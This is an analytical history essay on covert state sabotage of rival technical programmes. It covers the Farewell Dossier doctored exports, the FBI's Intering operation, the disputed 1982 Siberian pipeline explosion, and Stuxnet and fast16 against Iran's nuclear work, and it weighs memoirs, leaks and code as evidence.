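# Covert sabotage of rival technical programmes, from the Farewell Dossier to Stuxnet

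## What covert technical sabotage is and how we come to know of it

Covert sabotage is damage that one party does to a rival's equipment, designs or data while hiding its own role, and often hiding that the damage was deliberate. States have used it against each other's technical programmes for decades. In the early 1980s the CIA arranged for altered goods to reach Soviet buyers, after a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell had revealed what the Soviet Union was trying to acquire. In the late 2000s Stuxnet, a computer worm (malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine), damaged uranium enrichment equipment at Iran's Natanz plant. In both operations the attackers wanted the victim to notice the failures and blame the parts or its own engineers.

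### Definition and neighbouring activities

The word "sabotage" has no settled legal meaning, as the Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars* notes, and writers apply it to anything from arson to deliberately misfiling paperwork. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines it as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction here means the breakdowns, delays and quarrels that occur in every organisation, and the saboteur adds to them.

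That definition leaves open whether the saboteur hides. Thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded in September 2024 after secret preparation, but nobody ever took the explosions for a fault. Covert sabotage is the narrower case in which the damage itself can pass for bad luck or poor workmanship, or at least cannot be attributed to anyone. Rovner and colleagues distinguish "clandestine" operations, which the adversary does not notice, from "covert" ones, in which the adversary may well notice the trouble but not know who is behind it. Sabotage requires clandestine access and then produces visible effects.

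Espionage needs the same access as sabotage, but a spy wants the target's systems to keep running so that they keep yielding secrets. US law separates the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the statutory definition of covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the American role stays hidden, and notes an exception for intelligence collection. The distinction is harder to maintain in computer networks, where a target that finds an intruder may not know whether it came to spy or to attack. Williams (2012), writing in a law review, argues that the two kinds of intrusion are so hard to tell apart that the legal categories blur as well.

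Export denial also targets a rival's supply lines, but the rival knows about it. Governments monitor trade in the sensitive materials and parts that a uranium enrichment plant needs, and a buyer who is refused turns to smugglers. This gives a saboteur an opening, because a black-market customer cannot easily send a suspicious part back to the maker and ask whether it is genuine. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran bought frequency converters, the devices that set the speed of a motor, from various foreign suppliers, which it changed several times. A foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged some of the converters from Turkey.

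Military attack is the most overt way to stop a rival's technical programme. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The victim of an air raid knows at once when it happened and what caused the damage, and usually who did it. Kamiński (2020), in *Operation "Olympic Games"*, a study of the Stuxnet campaign, argues that sabotage let the United States avoid bombing Iran, and discouraged Israel from doing so, with much less diplomatic damage.

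### Three routes into a programme

Doctored goods are hardware, software or documents that look genuine but have been altered to fail or mislead later. Kamiński repeats press accounts that the CIA used a family of Swiss engineers to pass Iran defective power supplies, and that these wrecked about 50 machines at Natanz. An attacker can also hand over a flawed design, so that the target builds the mistake itself. Examples are a blueprint with one wrong detail and a cipher machine with a weakness that only the attacker knows.

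Malicious software is the newest route. Its payload, the part meant to do the damage rather than spread the software, can take over physical equipment, as Stuxnet did, or falsify the results of scientific calculations, as a program called fast16 did. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a technical study of Stuxnet by the control-system security consultant Ralph Langner, divides an attack on physical equipment into layers. The software travels through ordinary computers, manipulates the industrial controllers that run the plant, and uses them to exploit a physical weakness in the machinery. An attacker therefore has to understand the machinery as well as the computers. An attacker may also combine routes, for example by putting doctored software on a doctored chip.

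### Four dates, and why the third comes late

Each case has up to four key dates. *First effect* is the day the damage begins. *Fault noticed* is the day someone on the target's side sees that something is not working. *Sabotage recognised* is the day the target concludes that a person caused it. *Author named* is the day somebody identifies the saboteur, privately or in public. The detection lag is the time from first effect to sabotage recognised, so it can last years even if the target notices a fault within an hour.

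Suppose a turbine works buys 400 bearings through a middleman because the manufacturer will not sell to its country. A foreign service intercepts the crate and swaps forty of the bearings for copies in slightly softer steel, which last six months instead of three years. By the autumn, a row of turbines has seized. The engineers cut open a failed bearing and find soft steel, but careless heat treatment by the manufacturer could also have caused that, and so could ordinary counterfeiting, a common risk when buying through middlemen. If the chief engineer began by thinking innocent causes forty-nine times as likely as tampering, and soft steel is equally probable under either, the odds after the inspection are still forty-nine to one. To change those odds, the engineer would need to know whether the manufacturer's other customers got soft bearings and who handled the crate. But the works cannot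 ask the manufacturer, and the middleman has reasons to lie.

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a game-theoretic model of this kind of confusion. The attacker secretly distorts the target's evidence about its chances of success. The target blames itself for its failures and may give up, if sanctions are already making the project expensive. Sabotage becomes less effective as the target grows more confident that the attacker is capable of it, because the target then discounts its own failures. In the limit, the attacker gains nothing from sabotage but has to continue, because a target that expected sabotage and suffered none would grow bolder still. At the turbine works, the chief engineer's initial estimate of the odds therefore matters more than any defect in the steel.

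Historians have trouble with these dates for other reasons too. A target may recognise sabotage and keep quiet. Rovner and colleagues note that this gives it time to rebuild defences and study the saboteur's methods, and spares its leaders public pressure to retaliate. In such cases the published date is only the latest possible date of recognition. Targets also see sabotage where there was none. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the railway minister hinted at sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the broken track.

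### Gas centrifuges and why they break

Several of the best-documented cases involve gas centrifuges, and these cases are hard to judge without knowing how centrifuges behave when nobody is interfering with them.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. A typical power reactor needs 3 to 5 per cent and a weapon 80 to 95, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works*. The isotopes are chemically alike, so a plant separates them by weight. It turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a rotor, a tube that spins in a vacuum, in some designs at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute. Molecules with the heavier uranium-238 crowd slightly towards the wall, while the lighter ones stay slightly nearer the axis. A circulating flow along the tube carries them to opposite ends, where small pipes draw them off.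 The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is typically only 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in a single machine's enriched stream as in its waste stream, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Engineers therefore connect machines in parallel to form a stage, which raises the flow, and connect stages in series, which raises the concentration. The whole network is called a cascade. Until 2012, a cascade at Natanz had 164 machines in 15 stages.

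Spinning a centrifuge rotor faster improves separation but can also break the rotor. In theory, the maximum separation rises with the fourth power of the rotor's wall speed, so 10 per cent more speed gives 46 per cent more separation (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), though in practice it rises more nearly with the square. The rotor's material limits this speed to roughly v = √(σ/ρ), where σ is its tensile strength and ρ its density. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges*, describe what can go wrong below that limit. Nobody can balance a rotor perfectly, and the imbalance makes it vibrate. At certain critical speeds the vibration matches one of the rotor's natural frequencies and grows, and a long rotor has to pass through some of these speeds every time it starts up. Long running fatigues the metal. The gas is corrosive, and the inside of the machine must be free even of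 fingerprint oil. Wood and colleagues add that if the pressure rises too high, the gas condenses on the wall and unbalances the rotor, which then crashes.

Iran's main centrifuge, the IR-1, was less reliable than most. It was based on a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole, and by Langner's account Iran never got it to run reliably. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they failed and fitting valves that could isolate a failing one while the others kept running. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10 per cent a year.

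At that rate a cascade of 164 loses about sixteen machines a year, or between one and two a month. If sabotage doubled the rate, the cascade would lose nearly three a month, but a healthy cascade loses three or more in about one month out of six by chance alone, if the failures are independent. Across a hall of several thousand machines, a doubling would quickly stand out, but it would look like a bad run of centrifuges. Vićić and colleagues cite estimates that failures at Natanz rose to perhaps 20 per cent from about 2008. Iranian officials noticed, shut down whole blocks of machines and dismissed scientists.

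### Where the evidence comes from

The main sources for the oldest cases are memoirs that participants wrote years later. Memoirs flatter their authors, and outsiders can rarely check them. Rovner and colleagues complain that dramatic stories of sabotage leave readers thinking that a few daring operatives can change the course of a war. Targets tend to play down the damage. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that vigilance had prevented any harm. Albright and colleagues judged that if Stuxnet did hit Natanz, the inspectors' figures pointed to far more serious damage than Iranian officials had admitted.

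Court files and official inquiries draw on sworn witnesses and original documents. But a court examines only what the charge requires, and governments keep much of the rest classified.

Code is harder to dispute than memory, but analysts can learn less from it than people tend to assume. Langner worked out in great detail what Stuxnet's makers intended to do to the centrifuges, but still called the actual outcome unclear because no outsider knew how many controllers the worm had infected. He wrote that, in theory, the troubles of 2009 could have had a completely different cause. IAEA inspectors fill part of that gap by counting centrifuges and measuring nuclear material, which gives an independent record over time. But a count doesn't explain why the number changed, and a plant that replaces broken machines quickly, as Natanz could, may lose many between visits without the total showing it.

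We mostly learn who was behind an operation from leaks, and officials choose what they leak. The Modern War Institute's *Overclassification and Its Impact on Cyber Conflict and Democracy* argues that the US government keeps quiet about its own offensive operations and publicises those of its adversaries. Databases of cyber conflict cover far more incidents than any of these sources, which allows statistical comparison, but they can include only what has become public.

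### The selection problem

None of these sources includes sabotage that was never discovered. *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (Oppenheimer, 2024) examines how such gaps affect the data on cyberattacks. It follows attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) from attack to discovery to public report, and uses survival models, which analyse waiting times, to find what lengthens the delay. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state, and on whether the attack stole information, corrupted it or made it unavailable. Oppenheimer argues that the missing attacks probably resemble the known ones that took longest to surface, and that they are least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to have knocked systems offline. Covert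 falsification of one state's data by another fits this description rather well.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. A state starts ten operations in the same year. The targets recognise eight of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 years, and never recognise the other two. The median lag across all ten is ten years, but a historian writing ten years after the start knows of only five operations, with a median lag of three years.

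Some known cases of sabotage nearly went undiscovered. An early version of Stuxnet, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes as apparently active by late 2007, reached VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, that same year, but no anti-virus company understood it. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) even says that nobody would ever have found it without the later, cruder version. The fast16 program took longer still to come to light. It has a build date of 30 August 2005, and a copy had been on VirusTotal since 2016, according to infosecge's *fast16*, a summary of the research that exposed it. The public learned what it was for only in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably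 the United States, and says that the attackers used it against Iran. More than twenty years separate the build date from the disclosure, but this is not strictly a detection lag, since nobody has published the date of the program's first effect or said when, if ever, Iran discovered the sabotage.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits targets that caught sabotage within weeks and said nothing. But people on the target's side know about such cases, and people talk, write memoirs and open archives. When the target never recognises the sabotage, the public learns of it only if the attacker talks or an outsider finds the traces, as researchers did with fast16. The known cases are therefore more likely to understate the usual detection lag than to overstate it.

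The main cases, by starting date:

| Date | Target | Act | Route | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | Governments that bought Swiss cipher machines | Rigged encryption | Flawed design | 2020 |
| From 1982 | Soviet Union | Altered technology exports (Farewell Dossier) | Doctored goods | 1996 |
| 1982 | Soviet Union | Alleged Siberian pipeline explosion | Malicious software, if it happened | 2004 |
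| 2000 | Iran | Faulty blueprints for a bomb component (Operation Merlin) | Flawed design | 2006 |
| 2005 (build date) | Iran | Falsified calculations (fast16) | Malicious software | 2026 |
| 2006 | Iran | Defective power supplies at Natanz | Doctored goods | By 2008 |
| By late 2007 | Iran | Closed valves in centrifuge cascades (early Stuxnet) | Malicious software | 2013 |
| 2009–2010 | Iran | Altered centrifuge speeds (later Stuxnet) | Malicious software | 2010 |

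## Participants' accounts: the Farewell Dossier and doctored goods for the Soviet Union

Almost everything the public knows about American sabotage of Soviet imports in the 1980s comes from people who planned it or worked alongside the planners. The fullest account is by Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. In *Duping the Soviets* (1996), an article for the CIA's journal, he described how he came to propose the scheme and covered its results in one paragraph.

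### Vetrov and the shopping list

The scheme depended on Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer whose job in Paris in the late 1960s was to buy or steal technology. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, traces his betrayal to a drunken car crash there in 1970. Vetrov asked Jacques Prévost, a friend at the electronics firm Thomson-CSF, to help him hide the accident from his superiors. Prévost also worked with the DST, the French domestic counter-espionage service. In 1980, back in Moscow and disillusioned, Vetrov offered through Prévost to spy for France. He avoided France's foreign intelligence service, which he thought the KGB had penetrated. From the spring of 1981 he passed secrets to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market.

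Vetrov handed over about 4,000 documents, according to Weiss, or 4,000 pages, according to Oleson. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source in a private meeting at the Ottawa summit in July 1981. The French then gave the CIA the papers, which described Directorate T, the KGB branch that gathered foreign science and technology, and Line X, its officers stationed abroad. Vetrov evaluated Line X's material in Moscow and could therefore report what the Soviet Union had obtained and what it still wanted. He also named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations.

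The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) explains how the shopping list worked. Weisskopf (1985), in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.*, wrote that the report drew on Kremlin documents that a KGB agent had supplied to French intelligence, a description that fits Vetrov. Design bureaus in twelve defence industries requested the Western equipment and papers they needed. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, in its Russian initials) turned these requests into lists, set a price limit for each item and divided the work among the collecting agencies. It allowed more than 50,000 roubles (about $140,000) for papers on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 200,000 for research on missile defence. Some entries named the firm or person who had the item. A saboteur with this list would know what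 to offer, who wanted it and roughly what they would pay.

Line X was only one of the buyers. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, probably met several times as many requests as the KGB for some of the most important industries, including missiles and nuclear work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* counts at least six organisations collecting technology, including the Bulgarian and East German spy agencies. Doctoring only the goods that passed through Line X would have left much of the acquired technology untouched.

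### The proposal to Casey

Weiss went to see William Casey, the director of the CIA, in January 1982. He proposed that the United States itself supply items on the list, in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea and took it to Reagan, who was enthusiastic.

Weiss writes that the CIA's project leader and his colleagues compared the list with export licence applications and other intelligence to look for opportunities. American companies helped to prepare the altered products, and the agencies then placed them where Line X's buyers would find them. The FBI ran the work inside the United States, and the CIA ran it overseas. Oleson writes that shipments began within a few months, and that Casey kept the plan from Congress and from White House officials who favoured better relations with Moscow. Oleson also quotes the columnist William Safire, a former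 colleague of Weiss, as saying that the computer chips were designed to pass Soviet quality tests and then fail in use.

Thomas Reed, another former member of the council's staff, defended the scheme by arguing that Washington would never have tried it if the KGB had not been stealing, according to Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004).

### What Vetrov's arrest did to the list

Vetrov's reports stopped almost as soon as the operation started. In February 1982 he stabbed another KGB officer to death in Moscow and wounded the woman he was with. A court sentenced him to twelve years for the killing. According to Oleson, the KGB uncovered his spying only afterwards, when an incautious letter to his wife led it to interrogate him. Weiss and Oleson date his execution to 1983. Oleson adds that the West learned these details from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, in 1985. If so, the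 CIA may have spent up to three years shipping doctored goods without knowing whether the KGB had discovered the leak.

The list also began to go out of date. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the collectors met about a third of the requests each year. If every request had the same chance of being met, 44 per cent of those open in early 1982 would still have been open two years later, and 30 per cent after three. Meanwhile the VPK issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed requests a year, which Vetrov could no longer copy. But the requests that stayed open longest were probably the hardest to fill, and a buyer who has searched for an item for three years may not look closely at a seller who has it.

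The KGB's discovery of the leak was a more serious problem. Once its investigators had questioned Vetrov, they could work out which requests he had seen and inspect those purchases first.

Western governments then used the dossier to expel Soviet intelligence officers, which damaged the sabotage channel because Line X officers who went home could no longer acquire doctored goods. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief NATO governments, and by Weiss's count this led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson gives 47 expulsions from France and about 150 from other countries over the next year, and says that the KGB hurriedly withdrew another 200 officers. The expulsions are the best-attested result of the affair, because governments carried them out openly.

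Weiss wrote that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". But in September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense called the VPK's programme a "Soviet success story" and expected the collectors to satisfy more than 5,000 requests in 1981–85, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years. This forecast does not settle whether Weiss was right, because it probably rested largely on Vetrov's papers, which stop in early 1982. The Pentagon was also arguing for tighter export controls then, and had no reason to hint in public that some of the stolen goods were faulty.

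### The claimed results

Weiss claimed that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also claimed that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence, and that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. He did not mention the alleged pipeline explosion, a claim that first appeared in 2004. For this part of the article, he cited Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1995) and a conversation with James Fletcher, the head of NASA, but no government files.

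The shuttle claim is the easiest to check, and the evidence is against it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that, from the mid-1970s, NASA's unclassified papers gave Soviet engineers genuine information on the American shuttle's airframe, materials, computers and engines, saving them years of work on a "very similar" vehicle. Most of this happened before Weiss met Casey. The Americans may also have passed on a rejected design, but the Soviet engineers hardly depended on it. Oleson repeats the claim and wrongly adds that the Soviet shuttle never flew. It made one flight, without a crew, in November 1988.

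The claim about false data has better support. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* (1986) summarised a report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that the Pentagon had misstated technical data for more than two years, on subjects including high-speed microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* (1993) relayed a *New York Times* story in which four anonymous former Reagan officials described a programme to feed Moscow false information about the shield. Their account matches Weiss's on space defence.

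Nobody can check the turbines, the chemical plants or the tractor factory in the same way, because Weiss gave no names, places or dates. Soviet industry also often broke down without sabotage, and Weiss described its quality control as poor and its plants as badly organised. These ordinary breakdowns would have helped to hide sabotage from the Soviets, but they also mean that a list of Soviet breakdowns would not be evidence of sabotage now.

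The account of doctored chips is plausible, though their effect would have depended on how the Soviets used them. The Soviets used Western chips largely as patterns, and copied one Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept the equivalent of its American part number. Engineers who copied a chip's circuit would not reproduce a weakness in its materials, but a fault in the layout could pass into every copy. Machines for making and testing chips offered more scope for sabotage, since one bad tester can pass faulty chips for years. Oleson cites the historian Derek Leebaert for a story in which the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept a chip tester in Rotterdam that had been modified to work properly for only the first few months.

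Accounts of the scheme often cite Richard V. Allen and Reed as witnesses alongside Weiss. Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, said that his staff devised the plan and that the Americans fed the Soviets bad computer and oil-drilling technology. His account appears in a passage of Tim Weiner's *Legacy of Ashes* that Totten (2007) reproduced. But Allen left office in early January 1982, the month of Weiss's meeting with Casey, so he could hardly have watched the scheme in operation from the White House. Reed learned of it only about twenty years later, while researching a book, according to The Register (2004), so his version adds little independent support to Weiss's.

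### The FBI's Austrian salesman

Retired FBI agents provide stronger support for the doctored goods. They told reporter Zach Dorfman about a separate operation called Intering, and Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR* reproduces parts of his 2024 *Politico Magazine* article. In the early 1980s Rick Smith, an agent in San Francisco, recruited an Austrian-born businessman who already exported American electronics to Europe. The Austrian posed as a crook willing to sell banned technology to the Soviet bloc. NDTV's *Operation Intering* adds that he approached the Soviet embassy in Vienna. The Soviets there mainly wanted classified information and passed him on to the Bulgarians.

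The FBI tampered with the goods in several ways. Some arrived with what looked like damage from a rough journey. Others suffered a "chance" voltage overload when the buyers plugged them in, or wore out early. Precision tools were slightly inaccurate. Danny Crichton, who interviews Dorfman in Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, points out that this last method was so hard to detect because a factory with a new machine that is a few microns off may suspect its own calibration, its workers' training or the building's electricity before it suspects the supplier.

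The agents also let some goods through untouched so that the buyers would keep coming back. They worried that too many good parts would leave the Soviet bloc better off than if they had sold it nothing. In Crichton's example, only one device in four works, so the buyer pays four times as much for each usable device but may otherwise have had none. The FBI once filled a $400,000 order for computer hardware with 6,000 pounds of sandbags.

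Intering ran for years and sold the bloc millions of dollars' worth of sabotaged equipment. One Warsaw Pact capital even held a parade for the spies who had bought it. The FBI also learned from the Austrian's orders what Moscow was looking for, which must have made up for some of what Washington lost with Vetrov. Former agents have their own reasons to describe a success, but some of these gave their names, and they served in a different agency from Weiss's friends and described their methods in much more detail than he did. Their accounts make it much easier to believe that Americans sold doctored goods to the Soviet bloc, but they don't confirm any of the particular results on Weiss's list.

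### Would exposure have helped?

Weiss told Casey that the plan was "an operation that would succeed even if compromised". He reasoned that if a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets, being suspicious, would probably question and reject everything Line X had collected.

As an invented example, suppose a genuine stolen part is worth 100 to a Soviet factory, a doctored one does 300 worth of damage, and one part in twenty is doctored. A factory that suspects nothing gains an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 80 per part. If it learns of the scheme and can test each part reliably at a cost of 10, it throws out the bad ones and gains 95 − 10 = 85, so exposure leaves the Soviets slightly better off. For Weiss to be right, they must stop using the parts altogether and lose the full 80. That would be sensible only if no affordable test works and they believe that more than one part in four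 is bad.

Both conditions are possible. An ordinary test would miss chips that fail only after months of use, and a frightened ministry could easily overestimate the number of bad parts. Reed wrote that the Soviets had no way to tell sound equipment from bogus. But they also had less drastic options, such as keeping stolen parts out of critical systems or buying the same item from two sellers. Knowing about the sabotage could also be reassuring, as in the model by Vićić and colleagues, because a Soviet engineer who could blame the CIA for a bad chip would have less reason to abandon a sound design.

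The buyers' later behaviour also counts against Weiss's account. According to Weiss, the KGB knew by 1983 that Vetrov had betrayed its list. Yet in 1985 the Pentagon still described a vast and growing Soviet collection effort, and the Bulgarians apparently kept buying from the Austrian. The Soviet bloc may have become more careful, but no source shows it rejecting stolen technology wholesale.

Weiss was also wrong to think that such schemes cannot backfire. Dorfman cites an earlier case from a book by the journalist David Wise. In the 1960s the FBI used an American soldier as a double agent to pass altered chemical weapons research to the GRU. Wise writes that the alterations were too slight and that the material helped Soviet chemists develop Novichok, an exceptionally deadly family of nerve agents.

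### "Never detected"

In his 1996 article Weiss called the programme a great success and said that it "was never detected". This is hard to reconcile with his argument to Casey. If the Soviets never detected the scheme, it can't have made them distrust their purchases, and its whole effect must have come from parts that failed and misleading plans.

The same passage says that *Aviation Week* reported the programme. The magazine's 1986 story was mainly about falsified data, judging by *Time*'s summary, which adds that four senators had raised the matter with the Senate's intelligence committee. But The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*, a reprint of a 2004 *Washington Post* article, says that the magazine also published some details of the flawed technology. Soviet analysts are unlikely to have missed this coverage. The CIA even produced a study of how the Soviets used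 such material, *US Stealth Programs and Technology: Soviet Exploitation of the Western Press* (1988). Weiss may have meant only that the KGB never traced a particular doctored item. Even that would be hard for an American official to know, since a target that finds sabotage can keep quiet about it.

Evidence from the Soviet side is thin and mixed. The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* (2004) quotes a retired officer, Mikhail Leontyev, who confirmed the KGB had a network for buying banned Western equipment but said it checked its purchases thoroughly. He was defending his old service, and he didn't say what the checks had found. An inspection on arrival would catch a crude fake but could miss a chip designed to fail after some months of use.

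General Nikolai Brusnitsin's 1990 account, which Thomas Rid discusses in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), is more damaging to Weiss. Brusnitsin described computers that the Soviets had found to be tampered with. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story also mentions declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage, though these contain nothing about the alleged pipeline attack. The tampering Brusnitsin described may have been meant for eavesdropping rather than sabotage, and nothing ties the computers to the programme that Weiss proposed. If they did belong to it, the Soviets recognised at least some of the tampering within about eight years of the first shipments. According to Dorfman, the buyers in the FBI's operation also grew suspicious after some years, and the operation ended.

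Oleson reports several earlier signs of Soviet awareness. The Soviet minister for science and technology concluded that someone had sabotaged the imports, and the defence minister wondered whether the KGB had supplied bad equipment to the troops in Afghanistan. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, warned that the Americans might be feeding it false data about the space shuttle. If these reports are true, "never detected" is false. But Oleson takes them from a documentary on YouTube, and they need better evidence before anyone relies on them.

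Declassified files have added little. The CIA has released *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, with the Pentagon's 1985 report enclosed, and the government has published Reagan's directives on economic policy towards the Soviet Union. These papers document Soviet theft and the American wish to stop it, but none records a doctored shipment. Further releases may not help much, because Reed wrote that nobody kept memoranda of the project. The most useful evidence would probably be the inspection and repair records of the Soviet factories that received the goods, if they survive.

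## Checking a famous claim: the 1982 Siberian pipeline explosion

Thomas Reed wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged software had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline. This is the most famous result attributed to the American scheme, but Weiss, Reed's former colleague, never mentioned it in print. If Reed was right, software destroyed a large piece of physical equipment more than 25 years before Stuxnet broke its first centrifuge.

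### What Reed claimed

The book extract in Nextgov gives the following account. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe, and wanted software to run its valves, compressors and storage. American suppliers refused, so the KGB sent an agent to steal the software from a Canadian company. Vetrov's documents had forewarned US intelligence, which altered the program with Canadian help before the agent got it. The program ran the pipeline well for a time, then reset pumps and valves to produce pressures far beyond what the joints and welds could bear.

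Reed called the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". American infrared satellites picked it up, and NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, feared a launch. The Air Force's chief of intelligence put the force at three kilotons, equal to 3,000 tons of TNT, but was puzzled that other satellites had not detected the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion would have produced. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, but he didn't tell Reed why for another twenty years.

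Reed himself remembered only an event that alarmed the White House. Everything that linked it to a pipeline and to the CIA came from Weiss, partly through notes that Weiss never published. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the book came out, so nobody could question him about it.

Reed also became less sure. dont_shog_me_bro's *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*, a page on a question-and-answer site, quotes his interviews and his critics at length. In March 2004 he told *Wired* that the software had run for four or five months before triggering a "pressure test", and that the planners had expected leaks all along the line, not an explosion. He added that the CIA had vetted his account, but the agency reviews such manuscripts for secrets, not accuracy. In October 2010 he told the journalist Kim Zetter, "I don't really know if it happened", and accepted that time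 might have changed both his memory and Weiss's.

### One story in many versions

The story of the explosion became public in February 2004, shortly before Reed's book came out, when William Safire told it in a *New York Times* column that the Taipei Times reprinted. Safire had known Weiss since the Nixon years and might have had his own information, but he quoted Reed on the pipeline. Princeton CITP's *Safire*, a blog post published the same day, warned that nobody had corroborated the story. *The Washington Post* then reported it from the book and an interview with Reed. An Ohio newspaper ran that report as *REAGAN ERA Book reveals sabotage by CIA*, The Moscow Times ran it under another headline, and London's *Daily Telegraph* wrote its own version from the *Post*'s extracts. All of these news reports relied on Reed for the pipeline story.

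Later writers made the story look better supported than it was. Schneier on Security's *Cold War Software Bugs* (2005) quoted the *Post*'s opening paragraph, including the explosion, and added that a CIA article from 1996 "also describes this". Weiss described the doctored exports in that article, including the flawed turbines, but mentioned neither pipeline software nor an explosion. The details also changed. The Baker Institute's *Canada's Natural Gas Distribution Network is the Latest Target for Russian Hackers* says the Americans tampered with computer hardware instead of software. An article quoted in The Daily Parker's *Back when we sabotaged an empire* (2020) names the Canadian company as Cov-Can, of Calgary, a detail a researcher could check.

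The versions do not even agree on when the explosion happened:

| Account | Date of the event | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Reed's published extract (Nextgov) | None given | Weiss |
| Safire's column (Taipei Times) | June 1982 | Reed |
| *Washington Post* report (The Moscow Times) | Summer 1982 | Reed |
| National Security Archive | Around Halloween 1982 | Largely Reed |
| Vasily Pchelintsev (The Moscow Times) | April 1982 | His own knowledge |

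*Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) carries some authority because it comes from the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. But the Archive said it had found no government records of the explosion and had relied largely on Reed's recollections.

### The fire near Tobolsk

Pchelintsev ran the KGB office in Tyumen, the region where the explosion Reed described most likely took place. In 2004 he told The Moscow Times that Reed's account was "rubbish", and that the book seemed to refer to a fire in April 1982 about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk.

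By Pchelintsev's account, the builders had failed to put a bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract with the temperature, or weights on it to hold it down in the marsh. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded. At night it cooled, shrank and snapped, and a spark lit the gas. The flames reached a parallel pipe 12 metres away and set it alight. Pilots saw the fire and reported it to Tyumen airport. Nobody was hurt, but the industrial city of Chelyabinsk, which the two lines supplied, went without gas for a day. Neither line belonged to the export route, and Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

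Pchelintsev had reasons to deny sabotage, since a pipeline disaster caused by software the KGB had stolen would have embarrassed both the KGB and his own office. Reed replied that the findings of any Soviet government commission should be dismissed because such commissions existed to protect state secrets. Pchelintsev also said that workers rebuilt the damaged sections in one day, which seems very fast. Gustafson (1983), in *The Soviet Gas Campaign*, a study for the US Air Force, reported that repair crews had to travel by helicopter and that leaks took a long time to fix.

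Otherwise, Gustafson's study makes the Tobolsk account easier to believe, and he wrote it two decades before the dispute about Reed began. He described an industry that put speed ahead of reliability and had frequent breaks and leaks. He also noted a similar danger further north, where warm gas could thaw the permafrost and let a pipe float and drift.

The Tobolsk fire came too early to be the sabotage that Reed described. Reagan approved the scheme in January 1982. If the software ran for at least four months before the explosion, the explosion could not have happened before May, even if the Soviets had installed the software on the day he approved the plan. Safire's date of June is barely possible, since the software would have to have been stolen, altered and installed by about February. Late October would fit much better, but the National Security Archive gives no source for that date.

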